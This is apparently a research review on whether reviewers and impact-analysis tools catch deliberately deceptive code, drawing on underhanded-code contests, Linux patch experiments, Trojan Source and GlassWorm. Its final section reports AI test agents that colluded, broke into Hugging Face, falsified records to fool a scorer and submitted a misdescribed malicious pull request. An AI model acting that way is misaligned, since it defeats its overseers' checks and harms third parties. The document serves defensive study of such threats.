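- One explanation blamed a swapped letter and digit, when the main cause was a misused arithmetic operator.
- Another mentioned a compiler option but did not record what it was.
- A third described a trick that was missing from the published program. Wheeler excluded this program, which left 40.
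- The fourth was worded so that it seemed to refer to a function the program never calls.

These mistakes are informative because the organizers knew every program was meant to cheat. Wheeler concludes that underhanded code can be hard to understand even for someone who knows it is malicious and has a hint about why.

Travis Fisher's entry, the one with the compiler option, has source code that counts votes correctly. The miscount comes from the build command, which changes the meaning of a name in the source. After Wheeler reported that the original command was missing, Horn, who no longer had it, published a substitute. An analyzer that read only Fisher's source would produce the same graph as for a program that counts votes correctly. An altered build script could mislead it in the same way. Wheeler considers the option extremely obvious, and a reviewer would probably notice it, but only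 if the review included the build command.

Most of the tricks were not exotic. Wheeler assigned 25 of the 40 programs to five familiar groups, including memory errors, misleading comments and characters that look alike. Many of the programs relied on mistakes that honest programmers also make. This may partly follow from the goal of such contests, since a flaw that resembles an ordinary mistake is easier to excuse. It also helps the defender, because programmers already have tools that look for ordinary mistakes. Wheeler chose five checks and recorded which programs each would catch:

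| Check | How Wheeler assessed it | Programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors | Mostly by prediction, since he did not run it on every program | 5 |
| Restrict macros, a C feature that replaces pieces of text before compilation | By judging what the restriction would prevent | 9 |
| Forbid names that readers could confuse with digits | By judging what a tool could find | 8 |
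| Colour the code and reformat its comments | By judging what this would reveal | 2 |
| Turn on a large set of compiler warnings | By running the compiler on every program | 15 |

Some programs appear in more than one row. Together, the checks caught 30 of the 40 (75%). The compiler should also have warned about misleading indentation in a 31st program but did not. Wheeler attributed this to a compiler bug and reported it. He judged that six of the remaining nine programs would make a reviewer suspicious, for example because they repeated a strange amount of code. The other three (7.5% of the 40) did not look suspicious. They contained ordinary-looking mistakes, and Wheeler suggests further automatic checks that might catch them.

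Only half of the 30 catches came from compiler warnings, the one check Wheeler ran on every program. The other half depend mostly on his judgement of what a rule or tool would have done. His expectations for AddressSanitizer seem reasonable, but it reports only errors that occur while the program runs, so catching a trick that waits for a certain date may require testing the program with the clock set to that date.

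Wheeler also chose the checks after studying the attacks. He acknowledges that some people may call this unfair, since he knew what to look for. He replies that he only wanted to show that a few simple checks can often detect underhanded code, and his method is adequate for that purpose. But the 75% figure does not predict how well the same checks would do on new programs. To estimate that, someone would have to fix the list of checks in advance and then apply it to another collection. Wheeler had asked for the full set of entries to the Underhanded C Contest but had not received it when he wrote the study.

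The study also doesn't show how many false alarms the checks would cause, because every program in it was deceptive. The compiler raised many other warnings, mostly about common mistakes unrelated to the trick. Wheeler rightly did not count these as catches, because a developer could fix them all and the program would still miscount votes. But on a real project, a reviewer would have to find the important warning among the others. Wheeler cites earlier research in which a well-known set of C coding rules produced far too many false alarms on real code.

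#### Authors who know about the checks

The 2004 entrants were trying to fool human readers and had little reason to avoid compiler warnings. An untrusted coding agent may be able to run the same compiler with the same warnings enabled before it submits a change, and could then discard any version that triggers one.

Wheeler's answer is to publish some of the checks and keep the details of others secret, so that attackers can't be sure of avoiding them all. He had suggested something similar in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which mentions searching for misleading code with tools that their developers never release. Keeping checks secret may work against an outsider who gets few attempts, but it probably works less well against an agent that submits changes every day, because the agent can learn something about a secret check from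 each change that fails it.

Wheeler also argues more generally that checks don't have to be perfect, as long as they make detection likely enough to deter people. In his view, underhanded code is hard to write because it must do a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing, and each additional check rules out some of the ways to do that. This argument is persuasive when the attackers are people who fear exposure. It is less clear whether an AI agent would respond to the same risk, but the checks would leave even an undeterred agent with fewer options.

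Reviewers may also improve with practice. Wheeler found the tricks easier to spot as he worked through the collection, and he suggests training reviewers on such samples. He admits that he may have improved only because the programs were sorted roughly from hardest to easiest. Many winners of another competition, the Underhanded Crypto Contest, exploited technical weaknesses in cryptography. Training in programming errors would do little to help reviewers catch these, and Wheeler thinks only specialists can review such code properly.

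### What a winning program can prove

The contests show that people can write short, readable programs whose flaws escape expert readers. The clearest case is the 2022 Solidity contest, where none of the judges found the trick in Richards's program until they opened the file that explained it. The judges were specialists in Solidity or its security, and they knew the program contained a deliberate flaw. They also found seven lesser weaknesses, so they had read the code with some care.

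One such program refutes the claim that careful reading always works. It can't show how often reading fails, because the judges picked it as the best of 18 qualifying entries. Suppose judges have a 95% chance of spotting the flaw in each underhanded program, independently of the others. The chance that they miss at least one of 18 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A contest can therefore easily produce a winner that nobody sees through, even if reviewers catch nearly everything. The announcements don't include how many of the other entries the judges saw through without help.

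Contests also differ from ordinary code review in ways that make a flaw harder to hide in some respects and easier in others. Contest judges expect a trick, while a reviewer at work usually assumes that the author is honest and may have many other changes to read. But a contest entrant can design a whole program around one flaw. A coding agent usually has to work within a program that other people designed, and its change should have some connection to the assigned task.

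David Wagner and Ka-Ping Yee tried a setting closer to this one. In a message reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner describes how they took Pvote, a voting program they had written to be as secure and easy to verify as possible, and added a bug chosen to survive the tests election officials commonly run. They then asked reviewers to treat them as untrusted adversaries who might lie about anything the reviewers could not check independently. But the reviewers also knew that a marked 100-line region contained at least one bug. Few reviewers of real changes get so much help, so this setup would probably overstate how often reviewers find such bugs.

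The judges in these contests also mostly read code, while a software team can run it. In Heintel's announcement, a judge comments that a good unit test or a fuzzer would definitely have found Richards's flaw. Wheeler notes that good tests would expose all the Obfuscated V entries that cheat on every date. Entries that cheat only under a special condition are harder to catch this way, because the testers have to think of that condition. Testing may also be less effective if the same agent wrote both the change and its tests.

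### How Solidity's developers used the results

From the start, the Solidity contests were intended partly to find flaws in the language. After the 2017 contest, Christian Reitwiessner, one of the language's lead developers, published its lessons, which Wheeler summarizes. Many entries had redefined a name that Solidity already uses. The developers had begun adding warnings about this shortly before the contest and continued afterwards. Another common problem, which they found harder to fix within the language, was that someone could send money to a contract without triggering the code that keeps its accounts.

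The winner of the 2020 contest used characters that change the direction in which text is displayed, so that reviewers saw two values in the wrong order. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020), published on 3 December, includes a comment in which Reitwiessner proposed that the language forbid this. Thirteen days later, Solidity (2020) released version 0.7.6 of the compiler, which rejects comments and certain pieces of text that don't properly reset the text direction. This protects every project that uses the newer compiler, even if its reviewers don't know the trick.

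Documentation alone gives weaker protection. The Solidity manual already described the order of evaluation that Richards exploited in 2022, but the judges missed his trick. They believed that most developers and security auditors were also unaware of the behaviour.

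## Did reviewers catch deceptive patches sent to Linux?

In two well-documented cases outside the contests, someone tried to get a deliberate flaw past the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The first was an anonymous attack in 2003, and the second was a university experiment in 2020. Neither put a planted flaw into a released kernel, but careful reading of the code was only part of the reason.

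### The one-character change of 2003

Ed Felten describes the first case in Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*. The master copy of the kernel's source was kept in BitKeeper, and changes to it needed approval. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so a program exported the approved changes to a second copy in another system, CVS. In November 2003, someone added two lines directly to the CVS copy.

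The lines were in a function called wait4 and looked like a check for an invalid combination of options. Part of the check seemed to test whether the user was root, the account with full control of the machine. But it had one equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, so it made the user root instead. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* reported that the change carried the name of David Miller, a long-time kernel developer, who had not written it.

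The export program detected that the CVS copy had changed. Jonathan Corbet, quoted in InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013), explains that every genuine change in CVS had a link to its record in BitKeeper, and this one had none. Larry McVoy, who ran the export program, reported the mismatch before anyone knew what the lines did. When other developers pointed out the backdoor, McVoy replied that he had missed it. According to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, the code never appeared in a release.

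This case says little about how well reviewers read code, because the attacker bypassed review. It better supports comparing copies of the code, which can expose an unauthorized change however innocent it looks. But that comparison would not have flagged an approved change, and an untrusted coding agent normally submits its work for approval. A call graph would not have exposed this change, because its two lines added no function call.

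### How a small fix can complete a flaw

In the second case, which did involve review, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota asked whether a stranger could get a vulnerability into an open-source project by offering a small fix. A security conference accepted their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, in November 2020.

Many vulnerabilities need several conditions, which can be in different parts of a program. If existing code meets all but one of them, the program has what Wu and Lu call an "immature vulnerability". It does no harm yet, so bug finders may not report it. A "hypocrite commit" is a change that repairs something minor and also supplies the missing condition.

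Their experiment used a common memory error called use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it. By then the block may hold something else, so the program can crash or an attacker may be able to take control of it. The error has three conditions: the program releases the block, it uses the block, and the use comes after the release. Suppose a program uses a block but never releases it. A patch that adds a release looks like a sensible way to stop wasting memory, but if the release comes before the program has finished using the block, the patch supplies the missing conditions and creates the error.

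Honest programmers make this mistake too. In one case Wu and Lu describe, someone added a line that released an object if the kernel failed to register a device. Other code already released the object after that failure, so the kernel used and released memory it had already freed. The flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

Wu and Lu also examined recorded kernel vulnerabilities for which they could find both the patch that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. Of these, 9.8% came from patches that changed fewer than 30 lines and added no new features. Maintainers, the developers who decide what enters each part of the kernel, wrote 37.3% of those patches. This is the best-supported part of the paper because it relies on known flaws rather than the disputed experiment.

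### Five patches under two false names

In August 2020 the researchers emailed five patches to kernel developers under two invented names, one of them James Bond. They later said that one of the five was a genuine fix sent from the wrong account. The researchers released the email threads in *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (University of Minnesota, 2021). Eight days later, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, gave its own account of what happened to the patches in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

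The table uses the researchers' numbering, which is not the order in which they sent the patches. The paper discusses only patches 1 to 3.

| Patch | Apparent purpose | Did it contain a planted flaw? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an error message | No, though the researchers thought so when they sent it | A maintainer accepted it and it entered the kernel |
| 2 | Fix a memory leak | Yes | Maintainers rejected it within hours |
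| 3 | Release a device after an error | Yes | A reviewer found a different problem, and the researchers sent no new version |
| 4 | Release a device after an error | Yes | A maintainer suggested moving the new lines, and the submitter then withdrew it |
| 5 | Release an object after an error | No | Maintainers ignored it because they had realized that the name was false |

None of the three flawed patches got into the kernel, but the threads show that reviewers recognized the planted flaw in only one of them, patch 2. In 2019 another programmer had sent almost the same patch in good faith. Maintainers had accepted it and later removed it because, according to the University of Minnesota researchers, it caused a use-after-free. One of the maintainers who received patch 2 remembered this and rejected patch 2 about seven hours after it arrived.

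For patch 3, the reviewer spotted another way the function could use memory after releasing it. He did not mention the planted error, but he recommended reorganizing the function to release the device at the end, which would probably have removed that error too.

The maintainer who read patch 4 asked whether the new lines would be better elsewhere in the function. Moving them would not have fixed the flaw, because a separate cleanup function already released the same device. The submitter then wrote that he had rechecked the code and that his patch was "meaningless". A real attacker could have followed the maintainer's suggestion and sent a revised patch with the same flaw.

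### Where the accounts conflict

None of Wu and Lu's three examples is a planted flaw that a maintainer accepted, although they claimed to have shown that the method was practical. The one patch that was accepted was correct. Mason and colleagues explain that its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. Wu and Lu have since agreed that the patch was valid and that their paper should have made this clear.

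The paper's description of its safeguards doesn't match the emails either. Wu and Lu wrote that as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, they revealed the flaw and asked the maintainer not to apply it, and that maintainers explicitly agreed to this in all three cases. The published threads contain no such exchange for any of the three patches. The plan depended on a gap between approval and merging, but in his first reply on patch 1, the maintainer said he had already applied it. The submitter then asked only whether the order of two calls mattered, and the maintainer thought it didn't.

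University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added to the confusion by stating that all four patches in the study had stopped at the review stage. This is wrong for patch 1. Less than two weeks earlier, Kroah-Hartman (2021), a senior kernel developer, had asked for that patch to be removed because the project does not knowingly accept anonymous contributions, though he acknowledged that the code was correct.

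Mason and colleagues concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended". They were right about the outcome but gave too much credit to reviewers' reading of the code. They do not mention that reviewers missed the planted flaws in patches 3 and 4. They also say the maintainer found patch 4 incorrect, although his email only suggested a better place for the new lines. The Board was not neutral, since Kroah-Hartman, one of its members, had taken part in the discussion of patch 2.

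The Board's wider audit is more informative about review because it covers far more patches. Developers re-examined 435 commits, or recorded changes, nearly all from people connected with the university's research group and sent in good faith. They judged 349 correct and found that 39 still needed fixing, though the 39 seem to include patch 1, which was removed only because it was sent under a false name. Other developers had already corrected 25 more, and one author had asked for a faulty commit to be removed. In total, about 15% of the commits were wrong when maintainers accepted them.

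Some of the uncorrected mistakes dated from December 2018 and had been in the kernel for more than two years. The Board's summary does not separate security flaws from lesser errors, and one university's patches may not be typical. Still, the audit provides much stronger evidence than the experiment does that small, plausible, incorrect fixes can pass review.

### The ban, the apology and the question of consent

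Months before the ban, security researchers complained in a letter to the conference's chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on developers, apparently without their consent. Wu and Lu replied in the paper that they were studying a process, not individuals, and that the university's ethics board had exempted the work. According to the Board's timeline, the exemption seems to date from December 2020, after the experiment was over.

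In April 2021 another member of the research group sent a few poor patches. Kroah-Hartman suspected a second experiment and called on other developers to reject everything from the university. The department confirmed the ban and suspended the research in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The researchers apologized on 24 April and withdrew the paper two days later. Kroah-Hartman at first refused to discuss the matter until the university met the Linux Foundation's demands. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, one demand was that future experiments on people should normally have the consent of those people. On 9 May Kees Cook, a member of the Board, thanked the group for a further apology and for its earlier repairs.

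The patches that led to the ban were not deceptive. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, pointed this out after the Board published its findings, and asked whether the kernel's developers owed the university an apology too. They had suspected deception where there was none. Eight months before that, the reviewer of patch 3 had spent time teaching a supposed beginner who knew that the patch was bad. An author's motives are hard to judge from a patch, so reviewers who have to judge them will sometimes suspect honest authors and sometimes trust deceptive ones.

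Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about the ethics. One of the people who had complained to the conference wrote that wasting someone's time without consent is a harm, and that universities must meet a higher standard than private companies. Another compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test staff, and noted that a real attacker would not have published a paper afterwards. A third replied that someone senior approves such tests, but nobody at the kernel project had approved this one.

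That reply seems right, and it suggests a better design in which researchers get permission from a project's leaders and consent from its reviewers in advance, without telling reviewers which patches are part of the test. The results would probably still overstate how much reviewers normally catch, because the reviewers would know a test was under way.

### What three flawed patches can show

The experiment had only three flawed patches. If each had the same, independent chance p of acceptance, the chance that maintainers would reject all three is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. So the result is compatible with a review process that accepts almost no such patches, but also with one that accepts more than half of them.

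The study also had no control group of comparable honest patches, some with accidental flaws and some without, from equally unknown contributors, so it could not show whether deception made a difference. The researchers chose the three patches in their paper after inspecting 200 candidates by hand, so even a higher success rate would not have applied to flaws in general. None of the flawed patches went through a second round of review, although revising a patch after comments is a normal part of kernel development.

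Wu and Lu tried to get a broader estimate from past patches. They counted use-after-free errors that maintainers caught during review and errors that got into the kernel, then calculated

catch rate = caught / (caught + missed).

The catch rate for their baseline group was 56.6%. They called their catch rates upper bounds because some missed errors are still undiscovered and so not counted. But they could also have overlooked errors that reviewers caught, for instance when a reviewer asked for a rewrite without naming the problem, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The 56.6% also covers only ordinary mistakes, which no one was trying to hide.

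Kroah-Hartman told Wu by email at the time that kernel developers constantly run many bug-finding tools on the public versions of the source. One of these tools might have found a planted flaw that a reviewer had missed, but the experiment couldn't test this because none of the flawed patches reached a public version.

### A tiny diff and the code around it

Although the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers, the idea behind it creates a problem for impact estimates. Suppose function A closes a network connection and function B later logs details of the connection. A main function calls A and then B, and both use the same record in memory. If a programmer adds one line to A that frees the record, B's behaviour changes because it now reads freed memory.

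B does not call A, so a backward walk from A reports the main function but leaves out B. The call graph contains every call but omits a data dependency, because it doesn't show that B needs a record that A can release. An analyzer could therefore find every call in a program and still understate the reach of this change.

A more detailed graph could include the data dependency, and the tool would then list B as affected. But it might also list B after a harmless edit to A, so the reviewer would still have to work out that B now uses the record too late.

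A more basic limitation is that scores based only on the edited lines ignore the rest of the program. The same one-line patch can be a good repair in a program where nothing uses the record after its release, but create a vulnerability in an otherwise identical program where something does. A tool that reads only the patch must give both the same score. This applies to Vercel's classifier and to any rule that counts lines or files.

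Patch 4, for example, added three lines, and the code that made them harmful was in the separate cleanup function. The maintainer read enough of the surrounding code to suggest a better place for the lines, but he did not notice the second release. A tool that traced where the kernel releases each object might have revealed it, but a low impact estimate would have given him less reason to look beyond the patch.

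Projects can also remove half-formed flaws before anyone completes them. Wu and Lu recommended this for the riskiest cases and complained that maintainers tend to refuse patches for bugs that do not exist yet. Kroah-Hartman disagreed, citing years of work on hardening the kernel, which limits the damage when a bug does occur. How much work the removal would take is unclear, because Wu and Lu's tools flagged thousands of candidates, but one of the three they selected by hand turned out to be harmless.

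## Can a reviewer and a compiler be shown different code?

The maintainers who read the University of Minnesota's patches missed some of the flaws, but they saw the same code that a compiler would have processed. A source file stores characters as numbers, which other software converts into text on a screen. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023), first published in November 2021, showed that an attacker can exploit this conversion to make a reviewer see a different program from the one the compiler builds.

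### How the displayed code can differ

Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, covers scripts that run left to right, such as Latin, and right to left, such as Arabic. It includes invisible characters that control text direction in lines that mix the two. Editors and web pages apply these characters when they display a line, but compilers typically process the text in the order the file stores it.

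A direction character in the middle of an instruction usually causes an error. But most languages allow such characters in comments, which compilers ignore, and in strings, which are text that a program handles as data. Display software ignores where a comment or string ends, so a direction character inside one can change where the surrounding code appears. Boucher and Anderson realized that the rearranged line can look like valid code. One of their examples appears to check that the user is an administrator before it prints a message. The check is really part of a comment, so the program prints the message for everyone.

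"Trojan Source" contains working examples in 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity had any defence before the attack was disclosed. That defence covered only some of the Unicode characters that control text direction, so the paper's Solidity example still compiled.

Look-alike letters cause a related problem. The Latin H and an identical-looking Cyrillic letter have different character codes, so a program can contain two functions that both appear as sayHello. A reader may think a call goes to one when it goes to the other. This technique worked in 10 of the 12 languages, although GCC rejected the C and C++ versions and the Rust compiler gave a warning.

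### A search of a billion commits

Boucher and Anderson asked GitHub to help find out whether anyone had used direction characters this way before. GitHub searched more than 1 billion public commits from January to mid-October 2021 for comments and strings that changed the text direction without changing it back, and found 7,444 matching commits. The characters had an innocent explanation in 98.8% of the results. Programming tools that insert the characters incorrectly probably produced most of these.

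The rest included obfuscated JavaScript, a demonstration in a security tool, and two public experiments by organizations that Boucher and Anderson had told about the attack in confidence. None of the cases they describe is clearly an attack on a working project. Rust contributors also searched every package ever submitted to the language's registry and found no attacks.

Although 98.8% of the matches were false positives, blocking every match would have stopped fewer than 8 commits in a million. Projects can therefore ban these characters much more easily than reflection, which legitimate programs use all the time. The search did not cover look-alike letters or other invisible characters, so it can't show how rare those are.

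### Who fixed it, and who should have

On 25 July 2021 Boucher and Anderson began privately warning the makers of affected software, and gave them 99 days before publication. Of the 19 suppliers they contacted, nine committed to a patch. Others dismissed the report quickly. Boucher and Anderson noticed that recipients tended to close a report at once if it didn't resemble a familiar kind of vulnerability. The paper records these responses:

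| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Rejects source files that contain raw direction characters |
| GCC, a compiler for C and other languages | Warns by default about misused direction characters |
| LLVM, another set of compilers | Added checks to a separate code-checking tool but not to the compiler, to avoid slowing it down |
| Java | No change, because its developers considered this a problem for editors |
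| GitHub and Bitbucket | Show direction characters as visible codes, and GitHub adds a warning banner |
| GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code | Show direction characters and possible look-alike letters |
| Emacs, an editor | Highlights suspected misuse of direction characters |

Russ Cox, then the technical lead of the Go language, sided with the Java developers on the day of publication. He argues in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021) that fixing compilers doesn't protect the other programs that act on text files. For example, Rust's compiler began rejecting the characters that day, but Cox saw no matching update to Cargo, Rust's build tool, whose settings file also allows comments and strings. A typical project has many programs that interpret text files but only one review tool and a few common editors, so he would fix the review tool and editors instead.

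Cox also thought the danger was overstated. Anderson had told Krebs on Security (2021) that the attack was bad news for projects such as Linux, which accept code from strangers after reviewing it by hand. Cox replied that reviewers rarely read such code closely enough for an attacker to need this trick, and that an attacker could use subtler flaws that are easier to deny. He added that the idea wasn't new, and linked to a Go example from 2017.

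Boucher and Anderson see compiler fixes as the long-term solution because these fixes would protect as much software as possible. They compare the problem to `gets`, an unsafe C function that most C compilers already warn about. Direction characters also survive copying and pasting, so an honest developer could unknowingly paste them into a project from a website. A compiler that rejects them would stop this even if nobody looked closely at the pasted code.

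Cox is right that a compiler check is incomplete if it leaves out build files. Åkesson's program, which needs no unusual characters, supports Cox's point about subtler flaws. But Cox also endorses the claim that any editor that colours comments would expose the paper's examples. Boucher and Anderson found that the colouring varied with the editor and the attack, and they doubt that most developers would investigate an odd colour. A project can use both kinds of fix.

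Corbet (2021), in *Exposing Trojan Source exploits in Emacs*, reports that Emacs developers disagreed over how to mark suspicious text. He also remarks that the attack had so far produced far more publicity than actual exploits.

### What the warnings still miss

GitHub's first warning, announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), covered only characters that control text direction. Since May 2025, GitHub has also warned about hidden text more generally, which it says AI is especially likely to interpret differently from how it appears (GitHub, 2025).

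These warnings don't help with look-alike letters, because those aren't hidden. James Fuller, a contributor to the data-transfer program curl, tested this by submitting a large cleanup of some of the project's scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike. According to curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), no reviewer or automated check noticed. When the project's founder made a similar change, GitHub marked the letter as different, but the old and new versions looked identical. GitHub later told the project that it was working on a fix.

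This is only one test, but it is more realistic than a contest because Fuller ran it on a real team during ordinary review. A compiler wouldn't have helped, since a web address can legitimately contain many kinds of character, and neither would a call graph, because the program makes the same calls whichever address it uses.

curl now runs an automated check that rejects any character outside the basic English set unless the project has approved that character or the file it is in. The check doesn't depend on a list of dangerous characters, so it should also catch tricks that nobody has thought of yet. It suits curl because the project's files are mostly plain English text. A project with users in several languages would need many more exceptions.

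### The effect on an impact estimate

Suppose a function appears to call checkPassword and then openAccount, but the first call is inside a comment. The compiled program calls only openAccount. An analyzer that processes the text as the compiler does will also record only that call, so its graph will be correct even though the reviewer misreads the code. Someone could discover the deception by comparing the graph with the code on the screen.

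But the impact estimate would not reveal it, because the list of affected functions is the same either way, as with Åkesson's program. The list can be completely accurate while the reviewer approves a change that removes the password check.

Boucher and Anderson tested compilers, editors and code-hosting sites but no call-graph tools, so this conclusion is an inference from how compilers treat the characters. It should hold for analyzers that use the compiler's own parser, which turns text into a program's structure, but it can fail for tools that only match text.

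Boucher and Anderson found that C# allows direction characters in variable names and ignores them, so two names that differ in the file can refer to the same variable. A tool that compared names character by character would treat them as unrelated and could miss a dependency. A tool that merged look-alike letters would make the opposite mistake and combine two functions that the compiler keeps separate. Using the compiler's parser avoids both errors. A project can also reject files with such characters before analysis.

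Text matching can fail in practice on text that people read correctly. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe senders who put invisible characters inside words so that email filters don't recognize the words. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) reports that one campaign sent up to 2.37 million messages on a weekday. Nearly all the compilers that Boucher and Anderson tested rejected invisible characters in function names, which limits this problem in code. But a risk rule that searches comments or strings for certain words could fail in the same way as the filters.

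An impact tool's output is also text. If a change affects both functions whose names look like sayHello, a correct list will seem to show the same name twice, and a reader may take the second for a duplicate.

A language model that reads the diff receives the stored characters rather than what the screen displays, so it may respond to text that a human reviewer can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether five leading models follow invisible instructions, and cites earlier work in which such instructions let an attacker extract data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Stripping invisible characters beforehand, as Vercel does, protects the model but also removes evidence of them, so a check that reports them should run first.

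People who supervise coding agents approve commands as well as code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's request for administrator rights may be authorizing a different command from the one shown on the screen. An impact estimate would not help, because the command may never become part of the program.

### GlassWorm

When Boucher and Anderson published, there was little sign that criminals hid code this way. Then in 2025, a campaign called GlassWorm used a different class of invisible characters to attack software developers. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, traces the technique to npm packages that his company, Aikido, found in March 2025. In October it appeared in Visual Studio Code extensions on Open VSX, a public registry. The malware stole passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency, and the attackers used the stolen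 accounts to spread it.

The first reports conflict on how serious GlassWorm was. Koi, the security company that named it, called it a self-propagating worm and counted 35,800 downloads. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, replied in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the malware did not spread by itself and that bots had inflated the count. It also declared the incident closed as of 21 October. Sixteen days later, Koi (2025) found three more infected extensions. Koi also gained access to the attackers' server and found a partial list of victims, including a government body in the Middle East.

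In March 2026 Makari found the same technique in at least 151 GitHub repositories. The attackers surrounded the hidden code with small, believable edits, such as bug fixes and documentation changes, that matched each project's style. He suspects they used AI, because writing so many tailored changes by hand would have taken too long, but he also suggests they may have adapted earlier commits.

On 26 May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut the attackers off from the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports more than 300 poisoned repositories. Related attacks continued. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reports two malicious editor themes with thousands of installs. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an attacker who used a developer's account,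 compromised in March by GlassWorm-linked malware, to replace the release files of a cloud company's command-line tool.

These totals don't measure how often invisible characters succeed, because some GlassWorm packages relied on install scripts instead, and SC Media reports that later extensions fetched the malware through their dependencies. The campaign is also weak evidence about reviewers. According to CrowdStrike, the attackers used stolen accounts to force their changes directly into the main branches of GitHub repositories without needing approval. The campaign is better evidence about warnings, since Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* found that the protections developers had added after Trojan Source largely missed the characters GlassWorm used.

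GlassWorm can hide malicious code from both a reader and a call graph, but for different reasons. The code is inside a string that looks empty, and a short piece of visible code decodes the string and runs the result with JavaScript's eval. A parser reads every hidden character, but only as data, so the call graph contains none of the calls that the decoded program will make. Because the program runs through eval, the graph would miss those calls even if the string were in ordinary letters.

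Making the characters visible would therefore alert a reviewer but would not correct the impact estimate. The visible part of the attack was more useful to investigators. Makari found the 151 repositories by searching GitHub for the decoder. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that Koi first noticed the campaign because one extension behaved abnormally.

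## Does the evidence about human deceivers carry over to AI agents?

Humans wrote the contest programs, planted the XZ backdoor and sent the flawed patches to Linux. An untrusted coding agent could do something similar only if it had the skill and was willing to act against its operator's wishes, and it would succeed only if reviewers, many of which are now language models, failed to notice. The evidence is strongest on whether agents act against instructions and weakest on whether reviewers would catch them.

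### What agents can build

General coding ability is probably no longer the main obstacle. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents can also understand analyzers. In the CGRizz study, they worked out why three Java analyzers missed calls.

Success at writing or rewriting large programs doesn't show skill at deception. An agent doing that work can run the tests to see whether it has succeeded. To hide a harmful change, it would also have to predict what a reviewer will notice, and it would get little feedback on that before submitting its work. It could still check the impact estimate before submitting if it had access to the analysis tool.

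The length of the tasks that agents can complete is also a poor measure of this skill, because deceptive code can be very short, as it was in Åkesson's contest program and the flawed Linux patches. Writing that code required a good understanding of how other people would read it. None of the coding results above measured that understanding or came from a task in which an agent was asked to make an impact estimate too low.

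### The Hugging Face attack and its motives

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the agents' records on its premises for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

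The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

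METR used AI systems to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 cases, the agent expressed an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade its work. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A few held back on ethical grounds, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. So some agents have knowingly acted against their operator's wishes.

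Most of the agents were trying to pass a test, so this doesn't look like sabotage with a long-term aim. But that motive could be enough to make an agent lower an impact estimate, since the estimate is also an automated score that affects whether its work is accepted. The agents expected the scorer to read the records of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly, so many looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the falsified entries it found were small tests.

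METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but very little about how to avoid detection by people. The distinction matters less when people rely on those checks.

In the part of the incident closest to code review, an agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request containing malicious code in a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocuous title and message. This is a real case of an AI agent misdescribing a harmful change. However, the agent was attacking another company's code rather than changing a project it had been asked to work on, and METR does not report any attempt to mislead a dependency analyzer.

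The incident can't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary programming. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, given many of them impossible tasks, and switched off some safeguards because the test involved hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

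The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR grades such incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what it did to conceal this, which could include erasing evidence.

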